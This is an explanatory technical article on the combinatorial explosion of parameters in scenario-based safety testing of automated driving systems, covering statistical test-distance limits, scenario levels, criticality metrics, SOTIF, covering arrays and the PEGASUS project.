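# Combinatorial explosion of scenario parameters in scenario-based testing of automated driving

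## Why testing moved from kilometres to scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Scenario-based testing is a way of judging whether an ADS is safe enough to release. Engineers compile a catalogue of traffic situations, describe each one by parameters such as speeds and distances, and test the system on many variations of each, mostly in simulation. The method developed during the 2010s as an alternative to counting test kilometres on public roads. However, the number of possible variations grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so nobody can run them all. Engineers call this problem parameter space explosion, or combinatorial explosion.

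For decades, carmakers had tested cars by driving them long distances. Mercedes-Benz test vehicles covered 36 million km before the company released one generation of its E-Class. That was enough largely because every car had a driver. Testers only had to show that a licensed driver could control the car in a limited set of example situations, and could rely on the driver's general competence in all others. An ADS has no such driver, so its makers have to show that it can also handle situations outside the test plan. The obvious way to do that is to drive it in real traffic and measure how often it causes a fatal crash.

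### How far is far enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving that would take. Suppose a vehicle has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile, the same for every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs a distance so long that a vehicle with exactly that rate would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

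(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

When the failure rate F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the distance is about 3/F.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million km) without a single death, a distance found by dividing three by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

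The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies. Average human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance, so an ADS exactly as safe as they are would pass the test one time in twenty. It would need to be more than four times safer to have an even chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed when people do die. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. To show that an ADS is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need 11 billion miles and about 500 years.

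The required test distance is even longer on German motorways, because fatal crashes are rarer there than on other roads. Based on figures from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, there is one fatal crash per 662 million km driven on motorways, compared with one per 210 million km on all German roads. An automated driving system twice as safe as human drivers on motorways would have to drive about 6.6 billion km to have a 50% chance of showing that it is safer than they are, at a 5% significance level. It would probably have about five fatal crashes over that distance.

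The argument is weaker for less serious harms. Kalra and Paddock's failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which the 100 cars could drive in a month or two. Distance also accumulates once a service is running. Google's test fleet, from which the robotaxi company Waymo grew, drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, its cars had roughly three crashes with serious injuries or worse, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected from Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. This is substantial evidence, but it came from carrying passengers on public roads, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a new system onto those roads has no comparable evidence for that system.

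Evidence from one version of a system also does not automatically carry over to the next. The formula assumes a fixed failure rate, and nobody has measured the rate of a vehicle with new software. If a developer finds a fault after 200 million miles and repairs it, the repaired version has driven no miles. The repair may have removed one failure and introduced a rarer one, and on this method only another 275 million failure-free miles would rule that out. Learned components, such as an object detector or a planner trained on data, make this harder because retraining one can change its responses in situations unrelated to the fault.

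Restarting from zero is stricter than how engineers reason. In December 2025, in a discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected that anyone who builds a vehicle takes precautions that already justify some confidence in it. On this view, it is better to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence, and the group later extended this reasoning to a car that has changed. The researcher still thought that strong claims were hard to prove. The size of the credit depends on how much confidence one could justify before the driving began, and that confidence has to come from some other kind of test.

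### One cut-in at three levels

Any alternative to testing by distance driven needs a boundary on the conditions to be tested. That boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic. A motorway system's ODD might be roads with separated carriageways, at up to 130 km/h, in any weather except dense fog. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) treat the ODD as the set of all factors that can influence the system, together with their possible combinations. They know of no method for defining an ODD completely.

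Within the ODD, engineers describe traffic in scenes and scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the surroundings and everyone in them. A scenario describes how one scene develops into the next, usually over some seconds. The same scenario can be written at different levels of detail, and engineers usually use the three levels proposed by Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The paper proposes them because developers need contradictory things from a scenario. Experts discussing hazards early in a project want plain language, while a simulator needs a number for every quantity.

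A functional scenario describes the situation in words. For a cut-in, it could read: "The ego vehicle drives in the left lane of a two-lane motorway, and a slower car moves from the right lane into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle." The ego vehicle is the one carrying the system under test.

A logical scenario replaces the description in words with parameters, each with a range of values. It can also include probability distributions for how often the values occur in real traffic. Conditions can link parameters, such as requiring the car cutting in to be the slower one.

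A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and testers can run a scenario only at this level. The table shows the cut-in at the two numerical levels, with ranges and values invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–120 km/h, below the ego vehicle's | 72 km/h |
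| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–80 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–8 s | 4 s |
| Friction between tyre and road | 0.3–0.9 | 0.8 |

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following the standards, defines a test case as a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria. For the cut-in, the criterion might be that the ego vehicle neither hits the other car nor leaves its lane.

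The parameter space is the set of all combinations of values that the parameters can take. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) treats the parameter space X for n parameters as a region of n-dimensional space, and a logical scenario as a map that assigns a concrete scenario to every point of X. For the cut-in above, X has five dimensions. Because speed and distance vary continuously, X contains infinitely many points, and a test programme has to pick some of them.

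Neurohr and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario. "Concrete" might mean that everything in the scenario is fixed, second by second, or that only the starting conditions are. Testing requires something closer to the second meaning. A tester can fix how the other car moves but must leave the ego vehicle free to react, because its reaction is what is being tested. The same concrete scenario can therefore end quite differently with two versions of the software.

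Detail is lost when a scenario described in words is turned into numbers. The sentence about a slower car moving over also covers a van with a ladder on its roof or a car towing a boat, in drizzle or with the sun low behind it, but the table has no row for any of these. Menzel and colleagues wrote that a real logical scenario needs many more parameters than they could show in their example of a car following a truck. Zhang and colleagues go further and assume that no logical scenario fully captures its functional scenario, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. Adding parameters makes the model more realistic, but it also enlarges the parameter space.

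### Measuring how close it came

A simulated run that ends without a crash may have been safe by a wide margin or by a few centimetres. Testers distinguish these cases with criticality metrics, numbers that express how close a situation came to a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. A metric measures some aspect of that risk in a scene at a given moment.

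The oldest and still the most used, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time left until two vehicles collide if both keep their course and speed. When one car follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 20, so the gap of 25 m shrinks by 10 m every second:

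TTC = 25 m / (30 m/s − 20 m/s) = 2.5 s

If the ego vehicle brakes at once, it needs a gentle deceleration of only 2 m/s² to match the other car's speed before touching it. If its detector takes a second to register the other car, 15 m remain and the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s². The dry road in the example has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and allows nearly 8 m/s², so the vehicle can still brake in time. A slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3 allows about 2.9 m/s², which is enough if the vehicle brakes immediately but not if it detects the other car a second late. The cars therefore collide only when late detection and a slippery road occur together. TTC at the moment of the cut-in is 2.5 seconds in all four cases, because it doesn't depend on friction or detection delay.

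TTC has other gaps. If the other car cuts in 5 m ahead at exactly the ego vehicle's speed, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, although most drivers would be alarmed. Westhofen and colleagues found that TTC works well for car-following but poorly at intersections, where two vehicles' paths may well cross but a simple model rarely predicts that both will reach the same point at the same instant. They advise combining several metrics. One alternative is time to brake, the time left before braking must begin to prevent the collision.

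Testers search recordings of motorway traffic for low values of these metrics and add what they find to a scenario catalogue. They also use the metrics to judge simulated runs and to steer search algorithms towards parameters that produce worse values. In each case, the results can miss critical scenarios that the metric doesn't capture. Westhofen and colleagues warn that a catalogue built by filtering on TTC is unlikely to contain every critical scenario. The metrics in their review treat each road user as a black box, so they measure vehicles' positions and speeds but not what the ego vehicle's cameras have missed.

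### Hazards in a system with nothing broken

A car that detects a hazard too late on a slippery road can crash even though its camera works and its code runs as written. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover such crashes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a separate standard for them, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from an incomplete specification or from a component that cannot perform well enough. The introduction to a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), expressly includes functions that use machine learning.

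An insufficiency causes harm only under particular conditions, called triggering conditions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the first version of the standard, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes on a motorway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

ISO sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, and whether the developers know about them. The 2019 text used the words "safe" and "unsafe"; the standard now speaks of hazardous and non-hazardous scenarios, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) sets out. Using the newer words and the original numbers, the four areas are:

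- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. When engineers improve the system, or restrict its use so that the hazard no longer arises, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1. Before release, developers must argue that areas 2 and 3 are small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. They can use test results to support this argument for area 2, but area 3 by definition contains hazardous scenarios that nobody has discovered. In 2019 ISO asked developers to shrink area 3 as far as they could with an acceptable level of effort.

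Zhang and colleagues, building on the standard's annex, trace unknown hazardous scenarios to two origins. The developers may never have thought of a factor, such as the boat trailer, or they may have known every factor but never tested the hazardous combination, as with the late detection and the slippery road. More computing power helps with untested combinations, because they lie inside the parameter space and a good enough search could find them. It doesn't help with a factor the developers never thought of, because every simulated run leaves that factor out.

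### The premise and its price

Little happens on most test kilometres, which is a reason to test scenarios instead. During road tests of one emergency braking assistant, the cars covered 50,000 to 100,000 km between activations of its first stage, and the stronger second stage never triggered. If a system is challenged that rarely, nearly all the 275 million miles only confirm that it can follow a lane in light traffic. Testers could instead collect the challenging situations, vary them deliberately, and skip the rest.

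One drawback of scenario-based testing is that the failure rate on a hand-picked set of hard cases doesn't directly estimate risk. Failures per kilometre of ordinary driving do, because each situation comes up as often as it really occurs. A system that crashes in 3 of 1,000 chosen cut-ins may be excellent or appalling, depending on how often cut-ins like those three occur in traffic.

Scenario-based testing also requires someone to know which situations are challenging. A small gap and a high closing speed are a fair guide for human drivers and simple control software, but a much less reliable one for a learned component. In ISO's braking example, the motorway could have been empty, with only a road sign in view, and a tester filtering recordings for low time to collision (TTC) would have discarded the scene as uneventful.

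Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five cut-in parameters requires 100,000 tests, and each further parameter multiplies the total by ten. In 2018 Menzel and colleagues pointed to systematic ways of choosing: grouping values that should produce the same behaviour, testing at the edges of ranges, and combining values by rule. They added that this approach offered no way to determine how much coverage would be meaningful.

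## Counting the combinations for a motorway system

A realistic description of motorway traffic needs many more parameters than the five in the cut-in example. In 2019, two engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt counted the combinations for an "Autobahn-Chauffeur", a Level 3 system that drives by itself on the motorway while a person stays ready to take over when prompted. They used nine logical scenarios. Eight came from the German research project PEGASUS: driving on a free road, following another car, changing lane, passing an obstacle, reaching the end of a traffic jam, and having another car cut in, cut out or cut through. The ninth was modelled on the crash of a Tesla Model S in Switzerland in May 2016.

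For each scenario, the engineers listed the parameters that could affect the system and decided how many values of each to test. If there are N parameters and parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of combinations is the product

n = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

For the scenarios in the study, n came to about 10³¹. A computer cluster running a million simulations a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to run that many, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Just 31 parameters with ten values each are enough to produce this number of combinations. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel, cites the Darmstadt figure for the cut-in alone, about 8 × 10²³. That is less than a ten-millionth of the total, but the same cluster would still need 25 billion years to simulate it.

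### How step width drives the count

To get a limited number of values for a continuous quantity such as speed, engineers divide its range into steps, and one value then stands for a whole interval (a "bucket" in some test tools). They call this discretisation. The Darmstadt engineers illustrated the difficulty with the position of the sun. Seen from the car, the sun can stand in any direction from 0° to 360° and at any height from about −10° to 90°. The number of positions depends on the step width:

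| Step width | Directions | Heights | Positions of the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 36 | 11 | 396 |
| 5° | 72 | 21 | 1,512 |
| 1° | 360 | 101 | 36,360 |

Specifying the sun's position in steps of 1° instead of 10° multiplies the combinations of every scenario that includes the sun by 92. Testing only the positions in which the sun shines straight into a camera would save effort, but it could miss errors caused by sunlight reflected into the camera, for instance off the back of a tanker lorry. To catch these errors, the engineers argued, testers have to combine all positions of the sun with the positions and properties of the objects around the car.

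If the steps are too coarse, testers can miss a dangerous region of the parameter space that lies between two tested values. If they are too fine, testers run many redundant simulations. The right width is hard to know before simulating with several widths and comparing the results. The engineers did not solve this problem. They chose their steps by expert judgement and conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. In a scenario with 31 parameters, halving every step multiplies the number of combinations by 2³¹, or about two billion. A different choice of steps could therefore raise or lower the figure of 10³¹ by many powers of ten.

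### Covering every pair instead of every combination

Testers can run far fewer simulations if they cover every combination of values for only a few parameters at a time. A test set has t-wise coverage if every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. Engineers call the case t = 2 pairwise coverage, and they call a table of tests with t-wise coverage a covering array.

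The concrete cut-in from the previous section, with the ego vehicle at 108 km/h and the other car at 72 km/h, can serve as a small example. Let the gap be 25 m or 60 m, the road dry or slippery, and the sun high or low. These three parameters have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Gap | Road | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | dry | low |
| 2 | 25 m | slippery | high |
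| 3 | 60 m | dry | high |
| 4 | 60 m | slippery | low |

Each gap occurs with both road conditions and both positions of the sun, and each road condition occurs with both positions of the sun, which makes twelve pairs. A single test contains three pairs, so covering all twelve takes at least four tests.

Now suppose that a low sun makes the detector register the other car one second late. At a gap of 25 m, the ego vehicle can then still brake in time on the dry road but, as calculated earlier, not on the slippery one. At a gap of 60 m, it needs a deceleration of only 1 m/s², which is possible on both roads. The vehicle therefore crashes only if the gap is short, the road is slippery and the sun is low. This is one of the four combinations missing from the table, so the system passes all four tests. Three-wise coverage would reveal the crash, but with only three parameters it requires testing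 all eight combinations.

The reduction in tests is much larger when there are more parameters. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, considered a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the 20 inputs, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, so 4-wise coverage has to include more than 48 million of them. But every test covers one combination for each of the 4,845 choices, so 10,000 tests are enough in the ideal case and about 20,000 in practice. In general, a t-wise set for parameters with v values each needs at least vᵗ tests. The exponent is t rather than the number of parameters, and adding parameters increases the size of the set only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

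Because real parameters have different numbers of values, the Darmstadt engineers estimated the size of a t-wise set by multiplying the t largest of these numbers. This product is a lower limit, because the set must contain every combination of those t parameters' values. The estimate depends almost entirely on finely divided parameters, such as the direction of the sun, and is unaffected by those with few steps, such as lane width. A questionable choice of step width therefore affects the smaller test sets too.

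### At most six conditions

To choose t, testers need to know how many conditions must coincide before a system fails. If a microwave oven's software fails when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two, and pairwise tests will find the fault. To find this number for real software, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data, then still in development, and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

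If no failure in a system needs more than six conditions, 6-wise coverage is as good as testing everything, provided that the chosen values represent their intervals. *Our Research Program*, a later overview by Kuhn of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), again gives a maximum of six, this time for thousands of failure reports.

Failure reports underrepresent failures that need many conditions. A failure that needs ten, for example, occurs rarely, so users seldom report it, and engineers struggle to reconstruct it when they do. Of the 342 medical recalls in the data, 233 contained too little information to count the conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also restricted their conclusion to software whose variables take a few discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Driving meets neither requirement, since speeds and distances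 are continuous and a collision develops over several seconds of action and reaction. Kuhn and colleagues suggested that the method might still suit subsystems of real-time software.

No comparable failure data existed for automated driving in 2019. The Darmstadt engineers reasoned that traffic accidents usually have several causes, so testing one parameter at a time would not be enough. They assumed that automated driving would resemble other software to some extent, and took 3-wise coverage as the best case and 10-wise as the worst. The nine scenarios would then require 6.8 million tests in the best case and 6.7 × 10¹⁴ in the worst. Raising t by one multiplied the number of tests by about 14 on average.

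Detailed simulators cannot realistically run a million simulations a second. With 1,000 computers that each finish a scenario in ten seconds, the 3-wise set would take 19 hours and the 10-wise set more than 200,000 years. Whether anyone can run the tests depends mostly on t, which the engineers had to assume.

### Testing the layers separately

The Darmstadt engineers proposed to shrink these sets further by functional decomposition. Testers divide the driving function into layers that detect objects, classify them, predict their movements, plan a response and carry it out. They test each layer by itself, instead of always simulating the complete system, and judge it by what it passes on to the next. This requires them to translate a criterion for the whole vehicle into criteria for the layers. "No avoidable collision with an obstacle" might become a minimum distance at which the first layer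 must detect the obstacle, a limit on classification errors, and so on down to the braking.

One of the three ways the approach saves tests is by giving each layer a smaller parameter space than the whole system, since most parameters affect only some layers. For example, the sun affects a camera but not the brakes. In the study, this cut the test set by about half at high coverage, but increased the number of tests at low coverage because every layer needs its own tests.

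The engineers also assumed that a simpler subsystem fails from fewer simultaneous conditions and so can be tested with a lower t. Lowering t by one reduces the count by about a factor of ten, far more than the first effect does. No failure data supported this assumption either.

The remaining saving comes from the perception layers, whose parameters have the most values. Many motorway scenarios look alike to a camera, so testers can test perception once for the whole group instead of repeating it in each scenario. At low coverage, this removed more than half the tests. From 9-wise coverage upwards it added tests, because the shared scenario has to include all the finely divided parameters of the group. Together, the three effects gave these totals:

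| Coverage | Complete system | Separate layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130-fold |
| 10-wise | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | about 20-fold |

In the best case, the 1,000 computers would finish in under ten minutes. In the worst, they would still need almost 10,000 years.

In 2019 the engineers expected other parameters and step widths to change the absolute numbers but hardly affect the relative saving. In a 2020 dissertation on the method, *Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach concluded that the saving also depends strongly on the required coverage and the discretisation, and could reach two orders of magnitude. The factors of 20 and 130 are therefore best read as results for one set of assumptions.

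The engineers acknowledged that someone still has to prove that tests of separate layers can replace tests of the complete system. In the cut-in, the low sun delays detection and the slippery road weakens braking. A decomposed test programme varies the sun when it tests perception and friction when it tests braking, but never combines them. It catches the crash only if the limit on detection delay already accounts for the worst road. At a gap of 25 m on the slippery road, the longest delay that still avoids a crash is just under 0.8 seconds. If the engineers allow the detector a full second, which is harmless on a dry road, both layers pass their tests and the car can still crash. To set the limit correctly, they have to know in advance which conditions interact across layers, and finding such interactions is one reason for testing the complete system.

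Some systems also have no layers to separate. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2022) describes end-to-end designs, in which one trained model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Such a model has no separate detector whose output can be checked.

In a companion paper, *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the distance that a statistical road test would require into a number of scenarios and compared it with the number that testers could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one. That gap is far smaller than the raw count of 10³¹ suggests, and they thought that combining the approach with other savings could close it. However, the estimate uses road testing as its standard, so it doesn't establish that the simulated set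 contains the rare combinations. Amersbach and Winner also said that representative scenario catalogues and good enough simulation models of the sensors were still missing.

### Covering arrays on driving software

In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) later applied t-wise testing to version 6 of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool, also called ComOpT, allows for impossible combinations, which do not arise in the small covering array above. In their simplified example, the weather has three values, the road two (straight or a T-junction) and the manoeuvre three (driving straight on, a left turn or a U-turn). A left turn is impossible on a straight road, so 15 of the 18 combinations remain. They contain 20 different pairs of values, which nine tests can cover. ComOpT builds such a set by repeatedly adding the scenario that covers the most new pairs.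 It then finds a suitable place on the map and draws exact values, usually at random, from each category's range.

If a scenario passes without trouble, the tool adds another road user, timed to meet the ego vehicle at a chosen point. Li and colleagues found cases in which Apollo hit crossing pedestrians and others in which it failed to complete a simple right turn. Because adding road users is a form of search, it is hard to tell how much the covering array contributed. The simulator also gave Apollo the correct positions of all objects in place of its own perception, so rain or fog could not hide a pedestrian from it, and the tests covered only the later layers of the functional decomposition.

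Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compare the methods more directly in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. They tested two emergency braking systems, which are simpler than an ADS, in scenes with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The pairwise set had 978 tests and the 3-wise set had 21,418. For comparison, they ran ten random sets of 978 tests on each system, and ten sets of similar size from a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the scenarios with the lowest time to collision (TTC) and recombines them. They distinguished five types of crash by what the car hit and whether it hit a pedestrian from the front or the side.

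The search produced the most crashes. On the first system, 20% of its tests ended in a crash, compared with about 4% of both the random and pairwise tests. But it repeatedly found the types of crash that were easiest to produce. Only the 3-wise set produced all five types on both systems. The pairwise set missed one type on the first system, a collision with the vehicle ahead.

Part of this advantage may be due to size, since the 3-wise set was about twice as large as all ten random sets together. The 3-wise tests produced the collision with the vehicle ahead at nearly the same rate as random testing, twice in 21,418 tests compared with once in 9,780. The second system gives better evidence for covering arrays. In that system, 286 of the 3-wise tests and one of the 978 pairwise tests ended in a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while none of the 9,780 random tests or roughly 9,400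 search tests did. The difference in size can't explain such a large gap.

Three-wise coverage may still be too low for such systems. *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021) concluded from search results for two emergency braking systems that at least four parameters have to interact to produce critical scenarios with high probability. The 2023 comparison left open what value of t automated driving requires.

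Covering arrays also have the problem of step width. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a fixed list of speeds can't suit every scenario, because a speed that is representative on a straight road is not representative in a sharp bend. They used a covering array to combine intervals but drew a new value from the interval for each test. To compare the methods, they created 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and counted how many each test set exposed. With 80 pairwise scenarios, the drawn values exposed significantly more faults than values that experts had fixed in advance. The faults were changes to conventional control software, so the result may not extend to errors that a detector has learned in training.

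More recent work hasn't settled how fine the steps should be. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction, varying the ego vehicle's speed, the TTC and the road friction, and reported 100% coverage of the parameter space. If spread evenly, 1,880 runs cover about twelve values for each of the three parameters. The 100% therefore refers to a grid they chose, and adding a fourth parameter, such as the position of the sun, would lower it. Their results also show that an interesting region can be narrow. The conditions in which the car could neither stop nor steer clear, only soften the impact, occupied 1.9% of the feasible space. With five values per parameter, only about two of the 125 runs would fall there.

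Other researchers use generative models to write or draw new scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* and found no standard measures for evaluating the scenarios and too little coverage of particular operational design domains (ODDs). A generative model can introduce a factor missing from the parameter list, but it does not guarantee that any particular combination will be covered.

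### Six conditions and a trained network

The finding about six conditions comes from hand-written software. Programmers rarely write a branch that depends on more than a handful of explicit conditions, which plausibly explains why the numbers are so low. A trained network has no branches of this kind. It calculates its output from thousands of pixel values through many layers of weighted sums, and a change in the light or in a pedestrian's clothing alters a large share of those pixels at once.

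A simplified example shows how this could raise the number. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian if its score is above 0.5, and the score in good conditions is 0.9. Ten unfavourable conditions, such as dusk, rain, a dark coat and a dirty lens, each lower the score by 0.042. With any nine of them, the score is 0.522 and the detector still reports the pedestrian, but with all ten it falls to 0.48 and the detector misses the pedestrian. Six-wise coverage guarantees that any six of these conditions occur together in some test, but it doesn't guarantee a test with all ten.

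Real networks don't add up conditions so neatly. Two conditions may reinforce each other enough to cause a failure, which pairwise tests would find, so covering arrays can still reveal many faults in a learned component. But the way a network calculates doesn't limit the number of conditions needed for a failure to six, or to the ten that the Darmstadt engineers took as their worst case. Eleven-wise coverage of their scenarios would require roughly 14 times as many tests as ten-wise coverage.

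Dividing a range into intervals is also riskier with a learned component. Kuhn and colleagues considered it often reasonable to assume that software which handles one value in a well-chosen interval correctly will handle the rest correctly too. With hand-written code, testers can look up the thresholds and put the interval boundaries there. A network's thresholds are not written down, and its response may change within an interval that looks uniform to an engineer, for instance when the sun moves by two degrees and a reflection covers a pedestrian's legs.

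Testers of conventional programs can also measure how much of the code their tests have executed. NIST notes that such measures don't apply to many learned components, and that input coverage may be the only way left to judge whether the tests are adequate. For these components, testers would then rely most on input coverage, even though they have to guess its two main settings, t and the step width.

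A learned detector does offer one advantage if testers record its score as well as whether it passed. In the example, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.522 before anything goes wrong. A search algorithm can follow that decline towards the tenth condition, whereas testers who use a covering array choose all their tests before seeing any results.

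## PEGASUS and its successors

Eight of the nine scenarios in the Darmstadt count came from PEGASUS, a German research project that tried to turn scenario-based testing into a complete procedure for releasing an ADS. Its partners wanted to know how good an automated vehicle has to be and how its makers can show that it meets that standard. The project ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with a budget of about €34.5 million, including €16.3 million in public subsidies. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work. The 17 partners included five carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen), the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing organisation TÜV SÜD, several simulation companies and the Technical University of Darmstadt.

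The project worked with a single test object, the Level 3 motorway system described in the previous section. It drives at up to 130 km/h, follows other cars in stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes, brakes in an emergency and steers around obstacles. According to Hungar (2018), in the DLR presentation *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions*, the project left out entering and leaving the motorway, heavy rain, snow, fog and very slippery roads. The test scenarios also left out a person taking over the wheel.

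A narrow operational design domain (ODD) removes many combinations at once, including those with the slippery road in the cut-in example. But the system then has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD. *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its part of the project (by Speh, Brade and colleagues), describes how hard this can be. In the original design, the car estimated the friction of the road while driving and chose its speed for bends accordingly. The Bosch engineers objected that if the car detects in the middle of a bend that the road is too slippery, it is too late to react. The revised design relies on the road operator to warn the car by radio. If ice is excluded from the ODD, testers therefore don't have to check how the car brakes on it, but they still have to check whether the car is informed of the ice in time.

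### From requirements to a safety argument

The method begins with requirements, which engineers take from laws, standards and guidelines. In 2017 a German ethics commission declared automated driving acceptable if it promises to do less harm than human drivers. Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a presentation for TÜV SÜD, treats compliance with the safety standards as the necessary condition for release and this "positive balance of risk" as the sufficient one.

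Engineers also collect data from test drives, long-term studies of ordinary drivers, driving simulators and accident records. They convert the data to one format, calculate criticality metrics and assign each situation to a logical scenario. The database stores each logical scenario with the range of each parameter and, where the data allow, the frequency of its values. Engineers then add pass and fail criteria to turn the logical scenarios into logical test cases.

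In one of Steininger's examples, the ego vehicle approaches the end of a slow traffic jam in a motorway bend, in summer rain. The logical scenario has ten parameters, including lane width (2–4 m), ego vehicle speed (80–130 km/h) and temperature (10–40 °C). Ten values for each parameter give ten billion combinations. At ten seconds per run, the 1,000 computers from the previous section would take about three years to run this one scenario in all its combinations.

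Testers therefore select scenarios that each represent a group expected to make the same demands on the system. A program then varies the parameters of these scenarios, and experts add individual tests by hand, such as those that existing regulations require. Speh and colleagues point out that if the system passes the original scenario but fails a variation of it, the failure is evidence of a flaw in the grouping as well as in the system.

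Testers use simulation for all logical scenarios, searching for safety violations and the borders of the parameter regions where they occur. They then repeat selected cases with the real car on a proving ground, where computer-controlled cars serve as surrounding traffic and a soft target replaces the vehicle that the car might hit. Comparing the simulated and real results also tests the simulator.

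Finally, testers drive on public roads. They can choose the route, the weather and the time of day, but not the scenario. If something unexpected happens, they add it to the database. This is the only step in which testers can encounter a situation that isn't already in the database, but little happens on most kilometres.

Evaluators rate every test case in four stages and combine the results into one verdict. A car can fail some stages and still pass overall, as in Steininger's example, where it fails the first two. The verdicts support a safety argument, which links each goal to the methods and results that are meant to show it has been met. Speh and colleagues report that even project partners misunderstood this argument. It consists of reasons to believe that the method is suitable for proving safety, not that any particular car is safe.

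### Six layers and a finite catalogue

To describe a scenario completely, engineers need a way of noticing what they have forgotten. PEGASUS used a six-layer model, which sorts everything in and around the road into six groups:

| Layer | Contents in PEGASUS | Example parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Course and surface of the road | Radius of the bend, 600–900 m |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers | Position of a speed limit sign, 0–200 m |
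| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Length of a closed lane |
| 4 | Movable objects | Speed of the traffic jam, 0–30 km/h |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rainfall, 0.1–10 mm per hour |
| 6 | Digital information | Distance at which a radio warning of the jam arrives |

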